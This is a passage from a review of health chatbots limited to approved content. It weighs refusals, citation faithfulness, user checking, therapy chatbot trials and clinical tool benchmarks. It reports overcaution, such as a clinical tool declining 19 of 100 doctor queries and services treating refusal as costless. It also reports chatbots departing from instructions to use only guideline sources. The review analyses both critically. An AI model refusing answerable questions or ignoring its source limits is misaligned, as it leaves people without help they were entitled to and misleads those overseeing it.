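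Asking experts only about unanswered questions reduces their work but can still leave them with too much. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a chatbot for community health workers in Rajasthan that forwarded its "I don't know" cases to 15 nurses. The chatbot passed on an answer only if at least three nurses agreed. Over 107 days in 2024, it forwarded 264 questions and sent the nurses 6,915 prompts, most of which they ignored. Each question received 2.3 responses on average, so only 19 reached a consensus, and these answers took about 59 hours. By then the health workers had usually found an answer elsewhere.

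The internship programme got faster answers by letting students reply to each other. Half of the queries students answered closed within 9 to 15 minutes, compared with 47 hours for queries administrators answered directly. The rules required an administrator to approve each student's answer before release, but the records show formal approval for only 61 of 286. Queries with approved answers closed slightly faster than the others, so there is no sign that approval caused much delay.

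### The harm of a non-answer

The harm a non-answer does depends mostly on what the person does next, and there is little evidence on this. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, put 500 common health questions to general-purpose models in June 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not tied to any library, declined 19% of them, so removing the library does not guarantee an answer. The researchers did not follow users, and say they cannot tell whether people without an answer would turn to a worse source, see a doctor or give up.

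In interviews, CataractBot's users said that after an "I don't know" they turned to Google, friends and family. The logs also show that people asked again in other ways. One relative who wanted to know when to come to the hospital went on to tap nine of the chatbot's suggested questions.

Suppose a service declines 100 questions, 60 of the people who asked look elsewhere, and 20% of those 60 find a wrong answer and believe it. Twelve people are then misinformed, and none of them appears in the service's error count. If a wrong answer does the same harm wherever it comes from, the harm of a refusal (R) is at least 0.12 times the harm of a wrong answer (W). The service should then answer whenever it is more than 88% likely to be right. A developer who treats a refusal as harmless would set R to zero and answer only when certain.

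One reason to be stricter than this is that people may trust a hospital's chatbot more than a search result, which makes its errors more harmful. A wrong answer can also do more harm than no answer, because the person may not realize that the question is still open and may stop looking instead of asking a doctor. How much a delay matters depends on the question. A patient who wonders when to resume yoga can wait for the next appointment, but one who has sudden eye pain after surgery cannot, so the fallback for urgent symptoms should be an approved instruction to get help immediately.

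## Usefulness, satisfaction and the time it takes to check

An answer drawn from the system's library can still disappoint the user if it is long-winded, too technical, or a list of facts without a conclusion. Stricter designs produce more such answers, but their answers are also easier to check. Researchers have measured both effects by asking people to rate answers and timing them as they check the sources.

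### Seven systems and 480 questions

Worledge and colleagues compared all five designs using seven systems from 2024. Five of the systems started from the same source quotations for each question and presented them as snippets, quotation, paraphrase, entailed rewriting or open generation. In the sixth, GPT-4 answered without sources, and Google's Vertex software then looked for citations. The seventh was Google's Gemini, whose answers the team collected in August and September 2024.

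The 480 questions were of four kinds: ordinary Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that required combining facts from several passages, and health questions. Thirty-one crowd workers who had passed a screening task rated how useful each answer seemed, from 1 to 3, without seeing its citations. They were then timed as they judged, sentence by sentence, whether the cited sources supported every claim.

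| System | Average length in words | Sentences fully supported by their citations | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source snippets | 236 | All, by definition | – |
| Quotation | 57 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Paraphrase | 60 | 89% | 1.3 |
| Entailed rewriting | 33 | 85% | 1.9 |
| Open generation from chosen quotations | 38 | 76% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 with citations from Vertex | 34 | 43% | 3.1 |
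| Gemini | 48 | 17% | 1.0 |

The percentages pool all the sentences that the workers judged. The published average for Gemini is slightly lower, at 15%.

Perceived usefulness was over 200% higher for GPT-4 with Vertex than for the snippets, and citation support was over 50% lower. An average on a scale from 1 to 3 cannot rise by more than 200%, so Worledge and colleagues must have calculated the usefulness increase from a rescaled score, and it does not mean that people found the answers three times as useful. The snippets were also a low starting point because readers had to search through 236 words of web pages. Quotation removed most of that text. In a later sample, 410 of 554 quoted answers (74%) had the highest usefulness rating, so a developer who chooses quotation over free writing gives up much less usefulness than the 200% figure suggests.

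The fall in citation support also depends on more than how freely the model writes. When GPT-4 wrote freely around quotations chosen in advance, the sources of those quotations still supported 76% of its sentences. Support fell below half only in the two systems that searched for some or all of their citations after writing. Most of Gemini's unsupported sentences had no citation, possibly because Google limits citations to keep the product fast and easy to read.

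The workers rated an answer's usefulness by how satisfying it seemed. They often lacked the knowledge to tell whether it was true, so a fluent false answer could get the highest rating. They found Gemini's answers about as useful as the entailed ones, although its citations supported far fewer of its sentences.

### Different questions need different designs

Paraphrasing the quotations made answers no more useful for two of the four kinds of question, those that combined several facts and those about health. About half of the lower-rated quoted answers to questions that combined facts gave the facts without the conclusion, which a paraphrase is not allowed to add. For health questions, 80% of the lower-rated quoted answers were too long, and paraphrases were no shorter on average. Entailed rewriting, which is allowed to drop details and draw conclusions, raised the ratings for both kinds.

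The answers for third-graders improved at each step. The lower-rated quotations suffered mainly from their style, which paraphrase could fix, and entailed rewriting then simplified them further. Ordinary searches had more varied problems, including two that better wording cannot fix. In about a quarter of the lower-rated cases, the search had not found a suitable source, and in another quarter GPT-4 had missed the answer in the sources it was given.

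When a quoted answer did not get the highest rating for usefulness, its paraphrase did 65% of the time and its entailed version did 90% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate how much the rewrites helped, because some of the quoted answers will have got a low rating by chance and would have scored higher if rated again.

Worledge and colleagues also surveyed 200 people, divided equally among four generations. Those who had used both search engines and chatbots preferred search engines for high-stakes questions and chatbots for lower-stakes research. They valued search engines for their reliability, their range of sources and for showing where information came from, and chatbots for convenience and personal answers. The survey recorded what people said they would do, and its comparison left out tools that combine search with a chatbot because few participants had used one. Such tools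 are now common, so preferences may have changed.

### Timing the checks

To allow for differences in reading speed, Worledge and colleagues divided each worker's times by that worker's average for quoted sentences. Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer to check than quoted ones, and sentences from GPT-4 with Vertex took up to three times as long.

Sentences from GPT-4 with Vertex took longer to check partly because they had more citations each. But Gemini gave at most one citation per sentence, and its sentences still took longer to check than those of the four designs built on chosen quotations. The pattern remained when the team counted only fully supported sentences, so the extra time wasn't just spent looking for support that didn't exist.

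The workers were told to trust that every quotation matched its source word for word, which saved them time because they only had to check the context. Readers of a real product would save the same time only if software enforced the wording and they knew that it did.

Entailed answers had about 40% fewer words than quoted ones, but checking a whole answer took at least as long.

More capable models can easily quote sources exactly, but the quotations may not fully support their claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested 14 models on 222 synthetic clinical questions, with four medical guidelines as sources. Claude Opus 5 attached word-for-word quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. A quotation had to support every detail of a claim, so one that confirmed a drug but not its dose would fail. Because of this strict standard, the 37.1%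 is not comparable with the 90% for GPT-4's quoted sentences. Still, a reader who sees a quotation beside nearly every claim could easily assume that someone has verified the whole answer.

The way a system presents its evidence can save a lot of time:

- *HoT* (2025) had models highlight the facts that their answers relied on. Over 240 answers to arithmetic and reading questions, people needed about 47 seconds per answer, nearly 25% less than without highlights. The paper also cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate.
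- *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) compared showing people a selected set of evidence sentences with revealing the sentences in order of usefulness. Ranking raised the share of successful checks from 74% to 94%, and people read 2.5 sentences on average instead of 3.9.
- *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people judged answers about as well from a retrieved passage as from the full source, and did so faster.
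- *U-Lens* (2026) tested a tool that helps people decide which statements in a long answer to check. It cut the average time per check from 3.5 minutes to 2.7.

For a system with approved content, this favours showing the relevant passage beside the answer over linking to the whole leaflet. Even so, readers will not do many checks if each one takes nearly three minutes.

### Most readers do not check

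*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), a user study of several chatbots, found that participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants still reported high satisfaction, even with Qwen, whose references were less accurate. A developer who monitors only satisfaction might therefore never learn that the references are bad.

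Researchers also struggled to check claims, although checking sources is part of their job. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that matched each claim in an answer with evidence from academic papers. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the model's text less than they did with ordinary citations, but they edited it about as much. They liked the idea of checking each claim, but time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface made it difficult.

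*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes earlier work in which checking the sources made people better at deciding when to rely on an answer, but some who checked still relied on wrong answers. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of RAG systems, users' trust did not always match the quality of the answers.

If readers check one answer in eight and catch every error in the answers they check, they still miss seven errors in eight. Making checking three times as fast doesn't change this share unless they also check more often. Faster checking most helps people who have to check anyway, such as a nurse who must approve each reply before a patient sees it.

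### Scripted and generated replies in Woebot

Ratings of single answers don't show how people feel after using a chatbot for days or weeks. *Safety and User Experience* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of Woebot, a chatbot that teaches cognitive behavioural therapy techniques. In October 2023, the team recruited 160 US adults and gave each either a scripted or a generative version for two weeks. The participants did not know which version they had.

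| Measure | Scripted (79 people) | Generative (81 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 32 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems reflected accurately | 178 of 258 (69%) | 286 of 292 (98%) |
| Days of use | 9 | 10 |
| Sessions | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Exchanges | 342 | 267 |

When a user described a problem, Woebot restated it and asked whether it had understood. The accuracy figures measure how often users said yes. The scripted version failed almost a third of the time, yet its users were about as satisfied as the others.

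Woebot Health, the company behind the chatbot, suggests several reasons. People may feel that a chatbot is listening when it asks whether it has understood, even if its guess is wrong. The exercises rely on users examining their own thoughts, so they can work even when the chatbot's understanding is imperfect. Users may also have been unable to tell the versions apart. In the generative group, 66% correctly identified their version, compared with 34% in the scripted group, and most people in both groups thought they had the generative version.

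The scripted group had more exchanges, perhaps because its users were more engaged, or perhaps because they spent extra turns correcting misunderstandings. Campellone and colleagues partly favor the second explanation and suggest that the generative version may be more efficient.

The generative version ran mainly on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and took users through the same few exercises as the scripted version. Software first checked each message for signs that the user intended to harm themselves or someone else. If it found any, it withheld the message from the model and offered the user a list of helplines. A second check steered off-topic messages back to the exercise. The prompt prohibited diagnoses and medical advice, Microsoft's filter screened both the prompt and the reply, and a final program checked the reply's format and looked for banned words. The team later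 reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found no breaches of its rules. The trial therefore compared two ways of wording a structured programme and did not test whether people would prefer a freer conversation.

The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate difference in satisfaction. If 73 people in each group answered the final questionnaire, as they did for another question at the end of the trial, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.5 points in favour of the scripted version to 1.5 points in favour of the generative one. A 2.5-point difference is about 0.4 standard deviations. The team did not design the trial to detect differences between the groups. All 15 authors worked for Woebot Health, which also paid for the study.

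### Fifteen studies of depression and anxiety

In mental health care, whether people get better matters more than whether they are satisfied. Du and colleagues pooled nine studies of scripted chatbots and six of chatbots built on large language models. They expressed each effect as Hedges' g, the difference in improvement between the chatbot group and a control group, measured in standard deviations. A g of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The table gives the pooled effects with 95% confidence intervals.

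| Symptoms | Scripted chatbots | Language model chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51), 8 studies | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55), 3 studies |
| Anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37), 8 studies | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76), 5 studies |

Only the effect of scripted chatbots on depression is clearly above zero. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.27 means the average user improved more than about 60% of the control group did, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect.

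It is unclear whether scripted or generative chatbots work better. The estimates for generative chatbots are higher, but they come from so few studies that the intervals include both serious harm and very large benefits. When Du and colleagues compared the two types, the effect of scripted chatbots was 0.10 lower than that of generative ones for depression (interval from 0.75 lower to 0.57 higher) and 0.53 lower for anxiety (from 1.31 lower to 0.26 higher).

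More studies of the same kind would not fully settle the question, because the two groups of chatbots were used for different purposes. Most of the scripted ones offered psychological support or self-help exercises. Judging by their titles, two of the six language model studies tested education before surgery, and another tested support for breastfeeding mothers. The control groups also differed. Three of the five language model studies of anxiety compared the chatbot with nurses or doctors, while most studies of scripted chatbots compared them with self-help reading or no treatment. None of the 15 studies compared a scripted chatbot with a generative one.

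### Why a waiting list cannot settle it

Therabot, a generative chatbot trained on dialogues between therapists and patients, has some of the most encouraging results. Heinz and colleagues published a trial of it in 2025, and C4TBH, a research centre at Dartmouth College, summarises the findings. The 210 participants had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot for four weeks with daily prompts and kept access for another four, while the others went on a waiting list. Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group at both four and eight weeks.

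To see why this doesn't show that generated text is better than scripted text, divide the improvement in the Therabot group into four parts:

- N, the change that would have happened anyway
- A, the effect of attention, daily prompts and the expectation of help
- E, the effect of the therapeutic exercises
- G, the extra effect of generated replies

If the parts simply add up, the Therabot group improves by N + A + E + G and the waiting-list group by N. The difference is A + E + G, so G alone could be large, zero or negative. Isolating G requires a comparison with a scripted chatbot that uses the same prompts and exercises, which would produce N + A + E.

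Therabot's users gave it an average of 5.3 out of 7 for satisfaction, but the people on the waiting list had no chatbot to rate. C4TBH says future research should include an active control. Users also reported a working relationship with Therabot similar to the one between patients and therapists. Woebot, which is scripted, also scored well on its own measure of the bond with users, so a chatbot can do well on this kind of measure without generating text. Staff stepped in 15 times during Therabot's use over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected its inappropriate responses 13 times.

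*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which has authors from the company Slingshot AI, followed 299 adults who used a generative chatbot. Their depression scores fell by 0.93 standard deviations within ten weeks. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.27 for scripted chatbots, which is what remained after subtracting the improvement in a control group. The 2025 study had no control group, so its figure includes any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. People often start using such an app when they feel particularly bad, and many would have felt better ten weeks later anyway.

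Trials with active comparisons are starting to appear, but they are small. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) gave 45 people one of three ways to practise mindfulness for 30 days: a static web page, a general-purpose chatbot, or a chatbot with practice scenarios and guidance from dialectical behaviour therapy. People used the guided chatbot most regularly and had longer conversations with it than with the general one. The groups differed much less clearly in broader psychological outcomes so, as with Woebot, more responsive conversation did not obviously make people feel better.

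### Ratings from everyday use

Users in several studies have called scripted mental health chatbots repetitive, predictable and unable to deal with open-ended messages, according to *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025). But a scripted chatbot with a narrow purpose can still get high ratings. Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of one such chatbot in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*. JEM offers exercises of under five minutes and information about eating disorders, and people can type or use buttons. If it can't match a message to a scripted answer, it replies that it is "just a simple bot" and directs the user to the buttons.

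Average satisfaction was 76.1 out of 100 in the Australian survey (January to June 2023) and 78.8 in the Canadian survey (September 2024 to March 2025). About 92% of respondents said they had found the information they wanted, more than one might expect from a fixed script.

However, these respondents chose to fill in a feedback form, and the 8,194 sessions produced 230 completed surveys, fewer than three per 100 sessions. Someone who asked a question, got the "simple bot" reply and closed the page probably didn't fill one in. The researchers who ran the survey had also developed JEM.

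A larger study by Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, tested ten chatbots that write their own answers from approved sources. The chatbots were for people with rheumatic diseases in Germany, and each used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and the German medical guideline for one disease. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the chatbots gave 6,291 answers and responded that they could not answer in only 4.2% of cases.

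Users rated 2,671 of the answers and liked 92.9% of those. They left more than half unrated, so the share of all answers they would have liked could be anywhere from 39% to 97%. When they disliked an answer, users usually complained that it wasn't detailed enough. Of the 602 people who completed a questionnaire, 84% found the answers easy to understand, 67% found them trustworthy and 56% preferred the chatbot to a general internet search.

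The chatbots' popularity was also weak evidence that they had kept to their sources. A second language model rated only 45% of the answers as fully following the retrieved guideline passages. Its ratings agreed only weakly with a rheumatologist's, so that figure is uncertain. But Wilhelmi and colleagues confirm that the chatbots sometimes drew on GPT-4o's general knowledge despite instructions to use only the guideline. Some of those answers were clinically sound, so a user would have had no reason to dislike them.

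Other answers were wrong because the guideline they followed was out of date. One chatbot said that none of the drugs called JAK inhibitors were specifically approved for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of arthritis that affects the spine. In the feedback, a user pointed out that two of them, Rinvoq and Xeljanz, were. Most patients would not have known that and could have given the outdated answer a "like".

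## What the limits cost in answer quality

Patients often can't tell whether a medical answer is right, so their approval is weak evidence of its quality. In several studies published in 2026, doctors or other health professionals graded answers from general-purpose models and from tools that draw on selected medical sources. The results differ on which answers are better, and no study compared systems that differed only in the limits on what they could read or write.

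### Two clinical tools and three general models

UpToDate is a medical reference work that doctors have consulted for about 30 years. Its publisher, Wolters Kluwer (2025), announced a chatbot called UpToDate Expert AI in September 2025. According to the analyst firm Outsell, the chatbot draws only on UpToDate's content. Experts wrote that content, but a language model words the answers.

Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* describes OpenEvidence as a search engine and chatbot that summarises medical evidence for doctors. It draws on a wide range of medical literature instead of a closed library. Peer reviewers have assessed much of that literature for publication, but not for use by a chatbot that advises doctors.

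*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026) compared both tools with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all with web search. The study used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which resemble the US medical licensing exam, and 500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published with scoring rubrics. It also used 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had put to the hospital's own version of GPT. Twelve doctors graded the answers to these queries for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three doctors grading each answer without knowing which system had written it.

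The MedQA and HealthBench scores in the table are those given in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

| System | MedQA, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 | Hospital queries, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
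| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On the hospital queries, Google's automatic search summaries averaged 3.27, about the same as the two clinical tools. Grades of 3 and 4 counted as acceptable, so every system's average was in the acceptable range. Doctors often disagreed on an answer's grade, usually by one point, but all 12 ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

The doctors also flagged harmful content and hallucinations, and the systems did not differ significantly on either. But a test of 100 queries can easily miss rare dangers. A system that gave harmful advice in 2% of its answers would have about a 13% chance of giving none in 100 answers.

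UpToDate Expert AI declined 19 of the 100 queries, while OpenEvidence and the general models each declined between one and three. The comparison depends heavily on how Vishwanath and colleagues scored these refusals. They excluded refusals from a later tally of errors. If they also excluded them from the averages, UpToDate's 3.17 covers only the 81 queries it answered, and counting each refusal as a 1 would lower it to 2.76. If the 3.17 already includes refusals graded as 1, the 81 answers averaged about 3.68, as good as the general models, and UpToDate's whole deficit would come from its refusals.

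The error tally covers 101 notes that doctors wrote about low-scoring answers, and a note could receive several labels. UpToDate Expert AI received 20 labels, about as many as GPT-5.2 (21) and Claude Opus 4.6 (19), while OpenEvidence received 52. These counts are rough because the notes were optional. Of the 153 labels for all six systems, 55 were for incomplete content and 33 for omitting something critical to safety. Only four were for hallucinations or unsupported claims, including one for UpToDate Expert AI, whose answers Outsell had described as "without hallucination". A guarantee against added facts would therefore have prevented few of the faults that the doctors described.

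### Objections from reviewers and companies

In the first version of the study, GPT-4.1 alone graded the HealthBench answers. A reviewer for *Nature Medicine* objected that OpenAI had developed the test, the grader and one of the best-scoring models. The team switched to a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but these were the same models competing with the clinical tools. The team also added the hospital queries and the doctors' grades. After a second round of criticism, Vishwanath and colleagues agreed to treat the doctors' grades as their main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

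MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have learned some of the answers in training. The hospital queries were private, so this is unlikely to explain the doctors' grades. But the team had to type every question for the clinical tools into a browser, while software sent the questions directly to the general models. Hidden settings in the browser versions may have affected the answers. The team also ran some of the public tests on the clinical tools between September and November 2025, but tested the general models in February 2026.

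The reviewer also suggested giving all answers the same length or format. The team declined because doctors who use a tool get its format along with its content. Leaving the answers unchanged is reasonable for a hospital choosing a product, but it makes the medical content harder to compare. OpenEvidence had the lowest clarity score, 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge.

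Wolters Kluwer criticised the study's "limited, non-reproducible sample" and its lack of a rigorous clinical reference standard, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). The reproducibility objection is partly fair, because the team released its rubric and some sample queries but not all 100. According to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), Peter Bonis, Wolters Kluwer's chief medical officer, also argued that models grading HealthBench answers "tend to reward family resemblance", but this objection does not apply to the doctors' grades.

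A month before the study appeared, Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI evaluation must go beyond benchmark wins* (2026) proposed judging answers partly by whether they are faithful to trusted clinical content. This test would catch invented claims, but an answer could pass by being faithful to an outdated article, and the test would not penalize a tool for declining to answer.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged a conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that it had refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests.

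### A survey with the opposite result

Palmer reports that three days after the study appeared, OpenEvidence approached other researchers about a new comparison. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions from OpenEvidence's own users. The general models could again search the web.

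The 149 doctors worked in 36 US states and judged answers to questions from their own specialties. For each question, they saw two answers side by side without knowing which systems had written them. On each of five measures, they chose the better answer or said the two were about equal. The table gives the results for answers shown without citations. Each system's win difference is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

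| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

Many of the differences between answers were small. Doctors found OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and less accurate in 15%, and rated the two about equal in the rest. When only "much better" counted as a win, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell from 24.7 points to 9.6. GPT-5.5 may have lost some comparisons because its answers were usually shorter, and doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and complete. But doctors also favored OpenEvidence when its answer was shorter.

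OpenEvidence supplied the questions, emailed the survey to 12,000 doctors and paid those who took part. Only 1.2% of them completed it, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. None of the authors had ties to the company. Neither the doctors nor the statistician who analysed the results knew which system was which, so goodwill toward OpenEvidence could have helped it only if the doctors recognised its style. Doctors without accounts also preferred it, by 22.6 points on accuracy, compared with 33.8 points among account holders.

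The choice of questions is a more serious problem. Doctors may turn to OpenEvidence for the kinds of questions it answers well, and its developers have an incentive to tune it for those questions. The hospital queries in Vishwanath and colleagues' study may have favoured general-purpose models, because clinicians had chosen to put them to GPT. In both studies, doctors preferred the kind of system their colleagues had originally written the questions for.

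Even so, the choice of questions can't fully explain the disagreement. Feng and colleagues also used 187 HealthBench questions, and doctors again found OpenEvidence more accurate, by 14 points. In Vishwanath and colleagues' study, OpenEvidence had scored at least 14 points below every general model on a different sample from the same collection. The two studies used different graders, OpenEvidence had months to improve between them, and Feng and colleagues sent it questions through software instead of a browser. Any of these differences could have reversed the result.

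### Severe errors in advice to doctors

A third comparison also favoured clinical tools. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 cases from questions that doctors had sent to specialists, along with 1,000 variations. For each case, specialists rated possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by their likely benefit or harm. A severe error could be recommending a very harmful action or leaving out a vital one.

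The July 2026 version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical tools from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. The clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the language models, according to Palmer. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which an entailment check on the answer would miss. Prompts that encouraged completeness improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, although the clinical tools as a group still did better than the general models.

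Wu and colleagues also tested some clinical products by hand. Every product tested both ways scored lower by hand than through software. The two rounds took place at different times, but this supports the objection that browser testing put the clinical tools at a disadvantage in Vishwanath and colleagues' study.

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues report results for UpToDate Expert AI, so the favourable findings do not show how its closed library would have performed.

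### Advice about sedentary work

*Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior* (Zhang, 2026) compared approved text, a chatbot limited to approved text and a general model as sources of advice on long hours of sitting at work. The approved text consisted of excerpts from Chinese guidelines and World Health Organization fact sheets, which two occupational physicians had arranged as questions and answers.

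The chatbot ran on GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, and drew on 68 documents, many from the same organisations. Its prompt limited it to the retrieved passages and required it to say when they were insufficient. The general model was Doubao 1.6, a widely used Chinese assistant, without web access. Both answered 20 questions in June 2025. Nine physicians and public health specialists rated all the answers from 1 to 6 without knowing which system had written them.

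| Quality | Curated chatbot | Doubao 1.6 | Approved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | 5.07 | 4.17 | 5.13 |
| Safety | 5.23 | 3.96 | 5.22 |
| Usefulness | 5.03 | 5.01 | 3.41 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.98 | 5.02 | 3.04 |
| Completeness | 5.01 | 4.18 | 3.96 |

The chatbot's answers were about as accurate and safe as the approved text, but much more useful and easier to understand. They came close to Doubao's on both of these last two measures. On these questions, letting a model reword and combine approved content seems to have greatly improved the answers with little loss of accuracy or safety.

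The chatbot's lead over Doubao is harder to interpret because the two had different base models and Zhang had trained the chatbot further on about 1,200 questions and answers about sedentary work. At least two raters had safety concerns about two of Doubao's 20 answers, and their comments mentioned that the answers did not explain when to see a doctor. The chatbot's filters required such advice for serious symptoms, but a developer could add the same filters to Doubao without giving it a library.

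Zhang also cut off every answer at 400 Chinese characters. The chatbot's prompt included this limit, but Zhang doesn't mention one in Doubao's prompt. The cutoff may therefore have removed the ends of Doubao's answers, where advice to see a doctor often appears.

The ratings are unusually uniform. Doubao's average for usefulness was 5.01 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so nearly all of its 180 ratings were exactly 5. Nine people rarely agree so closely about 20 different answers, and the small differences between averages therefore deserve little weight. Zhang, the study's only author, had also helped create the chatbot's training material.

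### An experiment that would isolate the limits

None of these studies can isolate the limits' effect on answer quality, because the systems also differ in their base models, sources, search software, tuning and instructions. According to TechTarget, the makers of OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI do not publish which models they use. A clinical tool could lose a comparison because it uses an older model, even with an excellent library, or win with a mediocre library because its developers carefully tuned it to doctors' questions.

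A fair test would run the same model with the same search software on the same questions, and change one limit at a time:

| Version | What the model reads | What it may write | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The web | Anything | – |
| Library only | Approved content | Anything | The cost of narrower sources |
| Entailed | Approved content | Only what follows from that content | The cost of adding nothing |
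| Quoted | Approved content | Word-for-word passages | The cost of fixed wording |
| Selected | Approved content | One whole entry | The cost of not combining passages |

Before seeing any answers, experts would sort the questions by whether the library covers them, to separate gaps in the library from faults in the answers. The questions should come from several places, including a general chatbot and a specialised one, so that no version starts with an advantage. Doctors would grade the answers without knowing which version had produced them, and the researchers would report refusals separately.

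Such a test needs more questions than the 100 hospital queries. If two versions get different verdicts on 13% of questions, and one gives acceptable answers 5 percentage points more often, a study would need about 400 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Einarsson and colleagues compared a library with the open web, and Worledge and colleagues compared several wording rules, though with crowd workers as graders. A study that combined the two comparisons and used expert graders could measure separately how much each limit lowers answer quality.

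### Reasoning before a restricted answer

Researchers have isolated one possible loss in answer quality by testing the same model with and without a restriction on its output format. When a problem takes several steps, a model can write down intermediate results and use them in later steps, but not if the format requires the answer first.

Suppose a leaflet allows two painkiller tablets up to four times in 24 hours, at least four hours apart. At 11:30 pm, a user writes that they took two tablets at 7 am, 11 am, 3 pm and 7 pm, and asks whether they can take more. The library includes "You can take another dose now" and "You have reached the limit for 24 hours." The second reply is correct because the user has taken eight tablets since 7 am. The first would be correct if only the four-hour gap mattered. If a prefix tree restricts the model to writing one of these replies, the model has to choose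 without first writing down the total.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how output formats affected models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 76% of school mathematics problems correctly in ordinary text, 75% when the prompt asked for JSON (a format that other software can easily read), and 49% when the prompt also specified the fields to fill in. Almost none of its JSON answers had formatting errors, so unreadable output can't explain the drop.

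In another test, models had to join the last letters of several words. When GPT-3.5 Turbo ran in a setting that guarantees valid JSON, it put the "answer" field before the "reason" field every time, so the reasoning came too late to improve the answer.

Enforcing a format more strictly does not always make answers worse. GPT-4o-mini solved 95% of the mathematics problems when answering in ordinary text, 87% with the setting that produces valid JSON, and 92% with a newer feature that enforces an exact layout. On the last-letter test, it scored 86% with the newer feature and 83% in ordinary text.

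Restrictions often helped when the task was to choose from a list. In one test, models had to pick a diagnosis from 49 diseases, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better when it had to answer in JSON. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers reduced mistakes in choosing. Matching a simple question to a library entry is a similar task, so many selection systems may lose little from such restrictions. The risk is greater for questions that involve calculation or several conditions, such as the one about painkillers.

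The remedy is to let the model reason freely and restrict only its final answer. Tam and colleagues had models answer in ordinary language and then convert the answer to the required format. For most models, this worked about as well as leaving the answer in ordinary language, although LLaMA 3 8B lost some accuracy to conversion errors.

A selection system can do the same without showing users any unapproved text. In the painkiller example, the model would first add up the tablets in a hidden draft. The software would then use the prefix tree to limit the final choice to approved replies.

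Drafting an answer first takes longer and does not help every model, as Xu and Bouyarmane found when they tried it with two. The model still needs an option to decline, in case no library entry expresses its draft's conclusion.

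## What can be approved and audited before release

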